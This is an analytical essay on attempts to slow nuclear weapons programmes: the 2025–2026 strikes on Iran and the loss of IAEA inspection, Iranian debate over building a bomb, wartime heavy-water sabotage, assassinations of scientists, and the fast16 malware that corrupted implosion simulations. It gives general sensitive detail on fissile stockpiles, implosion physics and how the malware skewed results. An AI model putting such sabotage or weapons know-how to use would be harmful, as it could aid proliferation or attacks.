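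The estimate also depends on the uranium a country starts with. Iran had three working enrichment plants and about 9 tonnes of enriched uranium gas, most of it at low levels. The IAEA estimated that 440.9 kilograms of this had reached 60 percent. That portion contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for around ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further. With this stockpile, a few hundred advanced centrifuges in a single hall could finish the enrichment for a first bomb in weeks, whereas a country starting from natural uranium would need thousands of centrifuges.

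The equipment and expertise that survived therefore matter more than the enrichment halls that were destroyed. In *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by an Israeli security institute, Zimmt (2026) judges that Iran still has at least several hundred advanced centrifuges, its scientists and possibly some capacity to process uranium metal. He adds that in the months after the June attacks Iran worked to restore enrichment at Fordow, which the bombs had not completely destroyed, and at Pickaxe Mountain. He still calls the setback significant. Both judgements can be correct, because Iran lost its capacity to enrich uranium in bulk but no longer needed that capacity for a first bomb.

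### Uranium without inspectors

Inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium until the day before the attack. They had verified 432.9 of an estimated 440.9 kilograms and worked out the rest from operating records. Later references to "about 440 kilograms" repeat that estimate for 13 June 2025. A year later, the IAEA said it could not give any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

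On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody from the agency has seen it.

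Those tunnels also held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic around their entrance in commercial satellite images and asked to check the stock. Iran refused. The trucks could have been moving uranium out, bringing in earth to protect it, or doing something else. Before June 2025, the agency could have sent inspectors to find out.

Inspections in Iran broke down in stages. The inspectors left for their own safety at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps to restore inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted another resolution demanding information about the uranium. Some inspections had resumed at undamaged sites, but they stopped when the second war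 began on 28 February 2026.

Bomb damage is therefore only part of the reason inspectors lack access. The June 2025 strikes left thirteen of Iran's declared facilities undamaged, but inspectors got into only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power station, in the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi said at the 19 November board meeting that Bushehr had again been the only site inspected in the last quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed plants.

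Iran argues that normal inspections make no sense during a war. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports that officials called the IAEA's demands "irrational" in September. The argument is convenient for a government that might be hiding something, but it also has a practical basis, because Israel and the United States could use an honest inventory of the surviving uranium and centrifuges to find what they had missed. As long as Iran expects another attack, it has a motive for secrecy whether or not it is building a bomb, so its secrecy is weak evidence that it is building one.

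The agency's knowledge of Iran's programme was already incomplete before the strikes. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. By 2025, the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. Because of the strikes and Iran's response to them, it also lost track of the uranium, which was the most important part of the programme it still knew about.

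Even the United States appears to be affected by the loss of information. Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* (2026) reports that Washington offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The offer suggests that satellites and existing spies were not providing everything Washington wanted to know, but it does not prove this, since governments also offer money to unsettle an enemy's officials.

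### The war that began in February 2026

If the June attacks had delayed the programme by two years, Israel and the United States should not have needed to consider another attack until mid-2027. They attacked again after eight and a half months, so either they did not trust the longer estimate or they wanted something besides delay.

The attackers wanted to do more than delay Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's missiles, weakening its armed allies, sinking its navy, and overturning its government or at least removing its leaders. Preventing a bomb was also a stated aim, but Grossi and the Pentagon itself later played down that rationale. On the first day, the attackers killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him in March.

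Few of the targets were nuclear sites. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, which was already out of action. The heavy-water plant at Khondab suffered severe damage in late March. Iran also reported several attacks on the grounds of the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA saw a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Unlike Osirak in 1981, Bushehr was a working power reactor full of radioactive fuel, so a direct hit could have contaminated a wide area while doing very little to delay a bomb.

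None of this accounted for the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium. The best chance to deal with the stockpile came from negotiation. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed that, at a minimum, it would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end its sanctions. The two sides gave themselves an extendable 60 days to settle enrichment and the other outstanding issues.

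Diluting the uranium would have undone more nuclear work than the bombs did. After diluting it to 5 percent, Iran would have needed thousands of centrifuges again to reach weapons grade, and inspectors would have had to watch the mixing in person. A week after the signing, Grossi was confident that inspections would happen, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

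They did not happen. Two weeks after the two governments announced the deal, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil, and struck back. Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June, but the fighting and threats went on. The dispute that broke the truce was over shipping and had little to do with uranium. Because the war had many aims, the two sides had many issues to disagree about, and a dispute over any of them could put the nuclear terms at risk.

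By the autumn the United States and Iran were talking quietly again. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported on 9 November that Trump had given his clearest sign so far that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. Qatar said on 5 December that it was working with Pakistan and others to advance the talks (Ghanem, 2026, *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*), but the uranium was still unaccounted for.

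### The debate in Tehran

Whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb more likely depends on what Iranian leaders concluded from them. Some concluded that Iran should have nuclear weapons, as critics of the strikes had feared. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said on television that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. The month before, 71 members of parliament had called for nuclear weapons, compared with 39 who had asked for a change of nuclear doctrine a year earlier.

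These calls intensified after the ceasefire of April 2026. Zimmt quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, who argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of having a bomb and might as well finish building one. Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Revolutionary Guards, said that staying at the nuclear threshold had exposed Iran to attack without giving it a deterrent.

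The other side of the debate is larger than outsiders might expect and includes military men. In November 2025 Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, listed ten cases of attacks on nuclear-armed states. Zimmt fairly objects that some of these, such as attacks on American forces abroad, did not threaten the state's survival. Other Iranian writers doubt that a few bombs would be enough. One professor in Tehran thought Iran would need at least thirty, and have to test ten of them, before its enemies took the threat seriously.

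The 2026 war also gave opponents of building a bomb a new argument. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted world energy markets without a nuclear weapon. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said the strait was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". If Iranian leaders believe this, the war may have reduced their interest in a bomb by showing them a substitute. That would be only a partial success for the attackers, because closing the strait hurts them and much of the rest of the world.

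A third group wants Iran to leave the NPT and stay deliberately ambiguous about its nuclear programme. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes Iranian doctrine as moving from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. Iran used to let inspectors see how close it was to a bomb, and now it benefits from their absence. The reformist newspaper *Shargh* warned that Iraq had tried ambiguity after 1991 and was eventually invaded by the United States. It also doubted that Iran could keep its secrets for long.

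By mid-November 2026, Iran's parliament was debating a new nuclear doctrine and withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iranisches Parlament debattiert neue Atomdoktrin* (2026). A week later, Araghchi said that the doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it. AFP's *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine* (2026) adds that Mojtaba Khamenei had issued no decree overturning his father's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. On 5 December, at a conference in Doha, Araghchi hinted that the doctrine might change. He may have been preparing the ground for a decision or bargaining.

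Others think the decision is all but made. In the opinion article *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, Isfahani (2026) argues that Tehran is racing towards a bomb and the long-range missiles to carry it. His best evidence concerns the missiles. In March, Iran fired two towards the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, although it had long kept to a limit of 2,000 kilometres. On 31 October the new leader's website published an order to answer threats "with no geographical limit". This shows that the old leader's limit on missile range has gone, but not that the ban on nuclear weapons has gone too, since long-range missiles are useful to Iran even with conventional warheads.

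The same attacks can strengthen both camps. Suppose Iranian leaders value a finished bomb at 30 points, expect to lose 50 points in another major attack, and think they have an even chance of finishing a bomb before anyone stops them. Trying to build one is then worth 15 points. If the risk of attack is 10 percent when they hold back and 60 percent when they build, building adds 25 points to their expected losses, so they hold back. After two wars in nine months, they may think the risk is 40 percent even if they hold back. Building then adds only 10 points to their expected losses, so they build.

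But they also learned from the wars that their secrets were not safe. If they now give a hidden project only a 15 percent chance of success, trying is worth 4.5, less than 10, so they hold back again. Zimmt describes a similar lesson. For years Tehran had believed that Israel was willing to attack but unable to do enough damage, and that the United States was able but unwilling. The events of June 2025 proved that belief wrong.

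Zimmt recommends that Israel and the United States threaten the Iranian government's survival if it tries to build a bomb. In the example, such a threat works only if Iran is noticeably safer when it does not build one. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, has threatened to kill Mojtaba Khamenei, and the spokesman of the Iranian parliament's security committee called those threats sufficient reason to reconsider Iran's nuclear doctrine. Threats that apply whatever Iran does make holding back riskier, which helps the Iranians who want a bomb.

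### Time gained or sight lost

Supporters of the strikes can point to solid results. Iran's three working enrichment plants are wrecked or badly damaged. Iran also lost conversion plants and many of the people who ran the programme, and it learned that the United States would fight. By early December 2026, nearly 18 months after the first attack, it had not tested a bomb or announced that it was building one. Zimmt estimates that before June 2025, Iran could probably have built a first device within a few months of its leader's order.

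That last condition is in doubt, because American intelligence did not think that Khamenei had given the order to build a bomb. Iran might therefore have gone these months without one even if it had not been attacked. Critics can reply that Iran had no bomb before the attacks either, and that inspectors could then say where the uranium was. Now they cannot, the leader who forbade nuclear weapons is dead, and more Iranian politicians openly want them. Osirak gives this argument weight, since Iraq also had no firm plan for a bomb before its reactor was attacked, and adopted one afterwards.

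Iran is closer to a bomb than Iraq was in 1981. Saddam's scientists started enrichment almost from nothing and needed a decade to get near a bomb, while Iran's already have nearly finished material. But Iran is also watched more closely. Israel did not follow up the 1981 raid, and foreign intelligence largely missed what Iraq did next, whereas Israel and the United States have been watching Iran closely and have already struck a second time. Repeated strikes could keep a programme from recovering even if each one delays it by only months. The harm would also recur, and in the second round it included a regional war and the closure of the strait.

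Bombing should also be compared with diplomacy. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and inspectors gained better access than before. No air strike has done either. But several of the deal's limits were due to expire, and the United States withdrew after three years, so it did not offer permanent safety. The deal and the June strikes may have delayed Iran's programme by roughly the same amount, but inspectors could see far more of it under the deal.

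At present, the best-documented result of the strikes on Iran is that inspectors lost sight of its nuclear programme, which the IAEA has repeatedly reported. The strikes also caused physical damage that delayed the programme, but it is uncertain for how long. Their effect on Iran's effort is the least certain of the three and could outweigh the other two.

An inspection at Isfahan would do most to narrow the disagreement. If inspectors found all 440 kilograms still sealed in the tunnels, the case that the strikes gained time would be much stronger. If much of the material were missing, or the plant that inspectors never reached had working centrifuges, that would favour the critics. Signs of work on uranium metal or warhead parts since June 2025 would be stronger evidence than speeches in parliament, especially if the work went beyond the research Iran had been doing the year before.

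Even a full inventory would not explain why Iran had acted as it did. Historians would also need dated orders, budgets and staff lists from before and after the strikes, to see whether a decision to build a bomb followed the attacks or was already taking shape. A sharp rise in staff after June 2025, with no earlier order, would match the Iraqi pattern. An order from before the strikes would mean that Israel had been right about the danger, though with uranium still missing, it would remain unclear how much of that danger the bombs had removed.

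## What have physical sabotage and the killing of scientists achieved?

Years before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, saboteurs blew up equipment inside them and assassins killed people who worked on the programme. Sabotage and assassination usually destroy much less than an air raid, but they also tend to be less risky for the attacker, because a government that can deny its part is less likely to face retaliation. They target a scarce input, parts in transit from a supplier, a plant, or the knowledge in people's heads.

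Like an air raid, sabotage delays a bomb only if it holds up the slowest part of the work. Suppose a country needs four more years to make its fissile material and two to design a warhead, and does both at once. Sabotage could set the warhead design back by up to two years without delaying the bomb. But losing a year of enrichment would delay the bomb by a year, unless the country could replace the lost machines sooner.

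### Heavy water from one plant

During the Second World War, German scientists wanted to build a reactor that ran on natural uranium. It needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so that they split more uranium atoms. The practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, writes that the graphite the Germans tested absorbed too many neutrons and that the army would not pay to purify it further. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) also traces the choice of heavy water to shortages and wartime priorities. It rejects the popular story that a physicist's measuring error caused the choice.

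A tonne of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water. The only plant that made it in large quantities was at Vemork, in southern Norway, where the company Norsk Hydro had cheap hydroelectric power and got heavy water as a by-product of making fertiliser. Germany depended on Vemork partly by choice. At the end of 1941 two German chemists proposed a second plant in Germany, but the army preferred Norway because it was cheaper.

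*The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) describes four Allied operations against the supply. In November 1942, two gliders carrying British soldiers and one of the aircraft towing them crashed in bad weather, and 41 men died in the crashes or were later killed by the Germans. On 28 February 1943, nine Norwegians climbed down into the gorge below the heavy water plant and up the other side. Their demolition party laid charges on the 18 cells where the heavy water reached its final concentration, and all nine men escaped without firing a shot. The explosion destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water and stopped production for five months.

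American bombers attacked in November 1943. They killed 21 Norwegians but barely damaged the cells, which were in the cellar. The Germans still stopped production, which Waltham attributes mainly to their fear that more raids would endanger the making of explosives at the site. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was taking the remaining stock to Germany, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans.

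Jomar Brun, who had helped to set up the plant, calculated that Germany received 2.5 tonnes of heavy water from Vemork and might have received twice that without the attacks. German scientists thought a reactor would need 4 to 5 tonnes, so by that estimate the attacks deprived them of about half a reactor's supply. Their last experiment, in 1945, used 1.5 tonnes and fell short of a chain reaction. *Piles of piles* (2020) reports an estimate that the assembly had to be 50 percent larger to achieve one. If it needed proportionally more heavy water, the total would have been about 2.25 tonnes, slightly less than Germany had received. Heavy water was therefore not the only shortage. The experimenters also had too little uranium, and by Waltham's count the whole project never had more than 70 scientists.

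Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb, and it was no longer trying to build one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years, and that he had then dropped the bomb project by the autumn of 1942, before the gliders took off. Reed (2025) writes in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history, that German scientists came "nowhere close" to a weapon.

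The British could not have known this when they decided in the spring of 1942 to attack. They had good information about Vemork, where output was rising, but almost none about what the heavy water was for. From 1943 they increasingly doubted that Germany expected to have a bomb in time, but they carried on because they did not want to risk being wrong. Eighty people died in the four operations, none of them in the raid of February 1943. Given what a German bomb might have done, accepting those deaths for a small chance of preventing one was defensible, but the attacks did not prevent one.

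### Parts that fail

Iraq bought its reactors from France, so an attacker could get at them without going to Iraq. In April 1979 explosives damaged reactor cores in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, shortly before they were due to be shipped. A previously unknown group of French ecologists claimed responsibility. Most later accounts blame the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but Israel has never admitted it. The damaged parts were one of a kind, but the French repaired them because the manufacturer still had its drawings and tools and Iraq was still willing to pay. The delay seems to have been a matter of months, and two years later the reactor was close enough to completion that Israel bombed it.

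Saboteurs can alter equipment before it is delivered so that it fails in use. In 2006 a power supply failed at Natanz and wrecked about 50 centrifuges. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation later said that someone had "manipulated" the imported equipment, but he had a motive to blame sabotage, which is less embarrassing than bad workmanship. The evidence is better for some vacuum pumps that inspectors found in both Iran and Libya, which looked sound but did not work. In 2008 The New York Times reported, citing a European official, that experts at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States had altered them. In 2012 an Iranian member of parliament said that equipment from the German company Siemens had contained small explosives. Siemens denied doing any nuclear business with Iran, and nobody has produced evidence for the charge.

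Fifty centrifuges were a small loss for a country that went on to install thousands. The sabotage probably did more harm by making Iran suspicious of the equipment it bought, much of which came through middlemen. Once Iran had found one doctored part, it had to test the others or learn to make them itself. Testing slows a programme down, but a country that learns to make its own parts becomes harder to sabotage.

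In Operation Merlin, the CIA tried to mislead Iran with flawed weapon drawings. In 2000 a Russian engineer working for the agency left them at an Iranian office in Vienna. They showed a device for firing the explosives in a nuclear weapon, and American specialists had added hidden flaws. The CIA hoped that Iran would waste years on a design that could not work. The American reporter James Risen revealed the operation in his 2006 book *State of War*. In his account, the Russian noticed a flaw almost at once and hinted at it in a letter he left with the drawings, so the Iranians may have been able to correct the mistakes and learn from the rest. Witnesses disputed this account at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer whom a jury convicted of leaking the story to Risen. The trial confirmed that the operation had taken place, but there is no public evidence that Iran used the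 drawings. Still, the risk Risen described is real, because a false design has to be mostly right to fool an expert, and an expert who finds the errors can learn from the parts that are correct.

### Two explosions at Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked most of a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials admitted that the damage was significant and later called the explosion sabotage. A Middle Eastern intelligence official told The New York Times that Israel had planted a bomb, and other officials told the paper that Iran might need up to two years to recover. That estimate was too long. By the following spring Iran was running more advanced centrifuges at Natanz than before the explosion, partly because it had spare machines in storage. It also started digging a replacement facility into nearby Pickaxe Mountain.

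The explosion of 11 April 2021 cut the power to the underground enrichment hall. A sudden loss of power can destroy centrifuges, because as they slow down they pass through speeds at which they shake violently. An Iranian member of parliament said thousands of machines had been damaged or destroyed, while the foreign ministry said the damage was limited to the oldest model. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production.

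Inspectors could still count the machines then, and according to Reuters they found 20 chains of centrifuges working on 24 May. A senior diplomat said there had been 35 to 37 before the explosion, so more than half the plant was running six weeks later. Iran also said it would replace the wrecked machines with better ones. 500 centrifuges of a newer model that enriches four times as fast can do the work of 2,000 old ones. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent within days of the explosion.

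Iran blamed Israel for both explosions. Israel did not formally claim either, but Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of the Mossad, came close in a television interview in June 2021, hinting that the centrifuge hall no longer looked as it once had. The same month, drones attacked a centrifuge factory at Karaj. Horschig lists this attack among Israel's alleged operations. It damaged the IAEA's cameras there, and Iran did not agree to let the agency replace them until December, so inspectors could not watch the factory for about six months.

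Once a country expects sabotage, any accident can look like an attack. Eisenstadt (2026), in *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran*, cites reports that Iranian officials suspected sabotage behind a string of fires in the summer of 2025, and that one outlet counted fifty blasts and fires in the weeks after the June ceasefire. Some may have been Israeli attacks, and others may have been accidents, such as explosions caused by faulty gas pipes. Nobody outside the Israeli and Iranian governments can say how many of the fifty were attacks.

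### Scientists as targets

The Allies still feared a German bomb after the attacks on Vemork. In December 1944 Moe Berg, an American intelligence officer, took a pistol to a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist. Berg had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close. He gave none, and Berg let him live (Tobey 2020, *Overview*). Tobey adds that Heisenberg's former colleagues in America tended to overestimate his part in the German programme. Shooting him would have gained the Allies nothing, because he was in fact working on a small test reactor (Gottstein 2016, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*).

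Israel's first campaign of this kind was against missile engineers in the early 1960s, when Egypt was building rockets with the help of German specialists. Heinz Krug, whose company bought parts for the project, vanished in Munich in 1962. Tobey, following two historians of Israeli intelligence, says that the Mossad killed him. A parcel bomb killed five workers at an Egyptian factory, and a gunman shot at the electronics expert Hans Kleinwächter but missed. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel who had threatened an engineer's daughter, and the scandal contributed to the resignation of the head of the Mossad.

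Most of the Germans had left Egypt within a few years, and the rockets never had a reliable guidance system. The engineers left partly because of the threats and partly because West Germany found many of them good jobs at home. Even so, no other campaign of killing and intimidation has come so close to ending a programme. Egypt relied on a small group of foreigners who could escape the danger by going home, and its own universities could not supply replacements.

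The deaths connected with Iraq are harder to attribute. In June 1980 somebody beat Yahia El-Meshad, a leading figure in the Iraqi programme, to death in a Paris hotel room. Police never identified the killer. That year a bomb also hit the home of an Italian engineer whose firm was supplying Iraq. Israel is the suspect in both cases.

The first death on most lists of killed Iranian scientists, in 2007, may have been an industrial accident, but the later ones were plainly murders. Bombs killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in January 2010 and the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari that November, and another bomb wounded their colleague Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan died in January 2012. Iran accused Israel, the United States and Britain, and all three denied it. Most specialists suspect Israel, although Horschig notes that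 they are less sure about Roshan. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons project.

Abbasi-Davani recovered and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in 2011. Iran had about 8,000 centrifuges installed at the end of 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. The killings may still have set back other work, because most of the dead were not centrifuge specialists. But making fissile material was probably Iran's slowest step at that time, and the killings did little to delay it.

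In June 2025 Israel stopped hiding its role in such killings. The day after its opening attack, the Israeli military, or IDF (2025), announced that it had killed nine senior scientists and published their names. It later raised the number to eleven. One of the two it added, Mohammad Reza Sadighi Saber, had survived the first night, when his 17-year-old son was killed. Shortly before the ceasefire, Israeli missiles hit the house where he was hiding, according to Ynetnews' *'Iran's atomic bomb hope'*.

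Other counts are higher. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 dead. Little is publicly known about the eight who were not on the Israeli list. The Institute could not link them to the organisations that ran Iran's weapons work, although one had done research relevant to computer codes for weapon design. Another was a scientist's wife, and a third may have died only because a neighbouring building was hit. For the years before June 2025, the Institute counts six scientists killed, while the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark count ten in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. The totals depend largely on whether they include suspicious deaths and people on the edge of the programme.

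Israel went on killing scientists and officials in the next war. On 28 February 2026 the IDF (2026) announced the deaths of the head and a former head of SPND, the Iranian defence organisation that had inherited the weapons project. In March Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel had killed two more nuclear scientists (Defense Mirror, *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days*, 2026).

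### How much knowledge died with them

The Institute makes the best case that these people are hard to replace. Nine of the eleven on the Israeli list had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons programme of the early 2000s. Six knew about explosives or how to set them off at many points at once. Four were experts on the neutron initiator, the small part at the centre of a bomb that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. The Institute argues that the project was so secret that perhaps only a few people understood how all the parts fitted together. New recruits now have fewer people to learn from, and Israel also destroyed a copy of the project's archive. Other scientists have more reason to refuse to join after the killings and Israel's warnings over social media that they would die if they worked on a bomb.

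Some of the Institute's own evidence points the other way. The Institute quotes minutes of meetings in 2003, when the Amad Plan was being cut back, at which two of the scientists Israel later killed urged their colleagues to write down everything they had done. The eleven men averaged 60 years old, and ten had university posts. They had had two decades to train successors, and Abbasi-Davani had deliberately recruited from the universities. After the killings an Iranian official boasted that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of a university that had lost five said, more believably, that the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill.

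Tobey, writing about the earlier killings, doubted that such gaps matter much. A weapons programme has hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to run one can survive the loss of several. The attacker also has to guess who will matter next. As a project matures, the engineers and technicians who run the machines may become more important than the famous physicists, and outsiders are less likely to know their names. Jordan and Whitlark studied nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed weapons scientists. They also think such attacks are unlikely to end a programme, though they may delay it, and could make a government want the bomb more. Iran may have thousands of other nuclear scientists.

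These arguments fit the killings of 2010 to 2012 better than those of 2025. A programme has years to fill each post when its scientists are killed one at a time, but killing eleven in under two weeks also removes some of the people who would have replaced the others. By 2025, the slowest step was probably building the device rather than enriching the uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent and could finish enriching it quickly if it still had enough centrifuges. It would then depend on the people who knew how to build the device.

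American estimates show a modest effect. Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that before June 2025 US intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year. The bombing and the killings together therefore added roughly half a year, and nobody has published a way to separate their effects. By May 2026 the estimate had not changed, although Israel had killed the head of SPND in the meantime. David Albright, who runs the Institute, suggests that the killings have also made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, which such figures may miss. That doubt would probably matter more to a government that plans to rely on a handful of untested weapons than to one that wants only to frighten its enemies.

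The killings can also make a nuclear programme harder to inspect. The IAEA needs to know who does what in a programme and to talk to them. Tobey warned that a state could refuse to cooperate by arguing that naming its scientists would get them killed. In 2011 Abbasi-Davani came close to making this argument when he told the IAEA's annual conference that the agency should "clear its name" of helping the assassins. He offered no evidence that it had helped them, but he had survived a car bomb and had an obvious reason to keep his colleagues' names secret.

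### The objection and the defence

In peacetime, human rights law allows a state to kill someone deliberately only to stop an immediate threat to life. A scientist at a desk poses no such threat, and may be breaking no law of his own country. In war, an attacker may not target civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross does not normally count designing weapons as direct participation. In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, the American scientist Siegfried Hecker and Abbas Milani condemn all threats against nuclear scientists, whoever makes them, and point out that Iran's own government has also imprisoned and intimidated them.

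The IDF defended the killings by saying that the nine scientists had decades of experience in developing nuclear weapons and had played a central part in Iran's progress towards a bomb. Some of the scientists killed also belonged to the armed forces, whose members are lawful targets once a war has begun. Fakhrizadeh was an officer in the Revolutionary Guards, but he was killed before a war had begun. When the Red Cross consulted legal experts on the rule protecting civilians, some wondered whether it could hold for a person whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. Tobey does not defend the killings as just, but he expects any government that fears annihilation to put survival ahead of such rules.

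The argument that killing a few people is better than fighting a war had some force in 2010. It has much less for June 2025, when Israel killed the scientists as part of a war, many of them at home with their families. The argument also assumes that the victims were building a bomb, but American intelligence did not believe that Iran had decided to build one. Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, argues that the killing of Fakhrizadeh had less to do with preventing a bomb than with making trouble between Tehran and the incoming Biden administration. He cannot prove that, but Fakhrizadeh's weapons project had been suspended for years, and the killing came less than a month after Biden won the election.

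### When the damage lasts

Losses lasted when the target country could not replace them from its own resources. Germany had one source of heavy water and, after losing it, spent the next year disputing prices and patents without getting a second plant to work. Egypt had no guidance experts of its own to replace those it lost. Iran, by contrast, had spare centrifuges, a factory to make more and thousands of trained people, so explosions that looked devastating in satellite photographs delayed its enrichment by months at most. The sabotage at La Seyne-sur-Mer falls between these cases because Iraq could not have repaired the cores itself, but France could.

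Sabotage works best early, when a programme still depends on one plant, one supplier or a few experts, but that is also when there is the least evidence that a country is building a bomb. The saboteurs at Vemork cut off Germany's supply of heavy water after Germany had already given up on building a bomb. Iraq's programme had no firm plan for a bomb in 1980, when El-Meshad, who worked for it, was killed. By the time Israel could point to weapons research in Iran, Iran's programme had been training people for more than twenty years.

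## How has cyber sabotage of nuclear programmes worked, and how much time did it buy?

In the mid-2000s, the builders of two pieces of malicious software tried to keep their victims from knowing what they had lost. The first, fast16, corrupted computer simulations of nuclear explosions. The second, Stuxnet, broke centrifuges while the control room's screens showed normal readings. Engineers who saw the bad results would tend to look for the fault in their own work. After the explosions at Natanz, by contrast, Iran knew what it had lost and could start replacing it.

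### A simulated bomb that gives false results

A bomb designer needs to know whether the explosives will squeeze the uranium core hard enough. In an uncompressed core, many neutrons escape without hitting another nucleus. Compression packs the atoms closer together, so more neutrons hit a nucleus and split it. If enough do, the chain reaction grows into an explosion. A full test would use up scarce material and reveal the programme, so designers work out much of this on computers, and can use the same commercial software that other engineers use to study car crashes.

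According to *Fast16*, a May 2026 analysis by the security company Symantec, fast16 attacked two such programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. It altered only simulations of high explosives, not those of car crashes, and only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium metal normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion. Above that density, fast16 made the simulated pressure lower than it should have been.

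The error started small and grew with density. In one version, the pressure figure fell in a straight line from its true value at a density of 30 to 1 percent of that value at 60, so it would have been about 3 percent too low at 31 and 10 percent too low at 33. A cruder version, made for a different edition of the software, would have made it 27 percent too low at 33.

Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the malware was meant to make designers think a sound design was failing. They might then have added explosives or redone their calculations to fix a problem that did not exist. David Albright, of the Institute for Science and International Security, told her that the designers would probably not have found errors of 1 to 5 percent strange. He expected the main effect to be wasted time and low morale, and doubted that the false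 figures ever led to an accident with real equipment.

Symantec's own test complicates this account. When its researchers ran a corrupted simulation up to a density of 33, the uranium compressed more than it should have, presumably because the program treated the lower pressure as weaker resistance. Designers might therefore have thought that a good design was failing if they relied on the pressure, or that a bad one was working if they relied on the density. Symantec does not say which mistake they made, and adds that an expert might have noticed that the numbers were inconsistent.

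Nobody knows whether fast16 delayed any programme. It contains separate instructions for up to ten editions of the two programs, which suggests that someone used it against real designers. Symantec guesses that its developers may have added instructions for an older edition after those for a newer one. If so, perhaps the designers distrusted their results and went back to the older software, and the developers, who were still spying on them, then targeted that edition too. That would mean the designers had noticed something wrong, even if they suspected only an ordinary bug.

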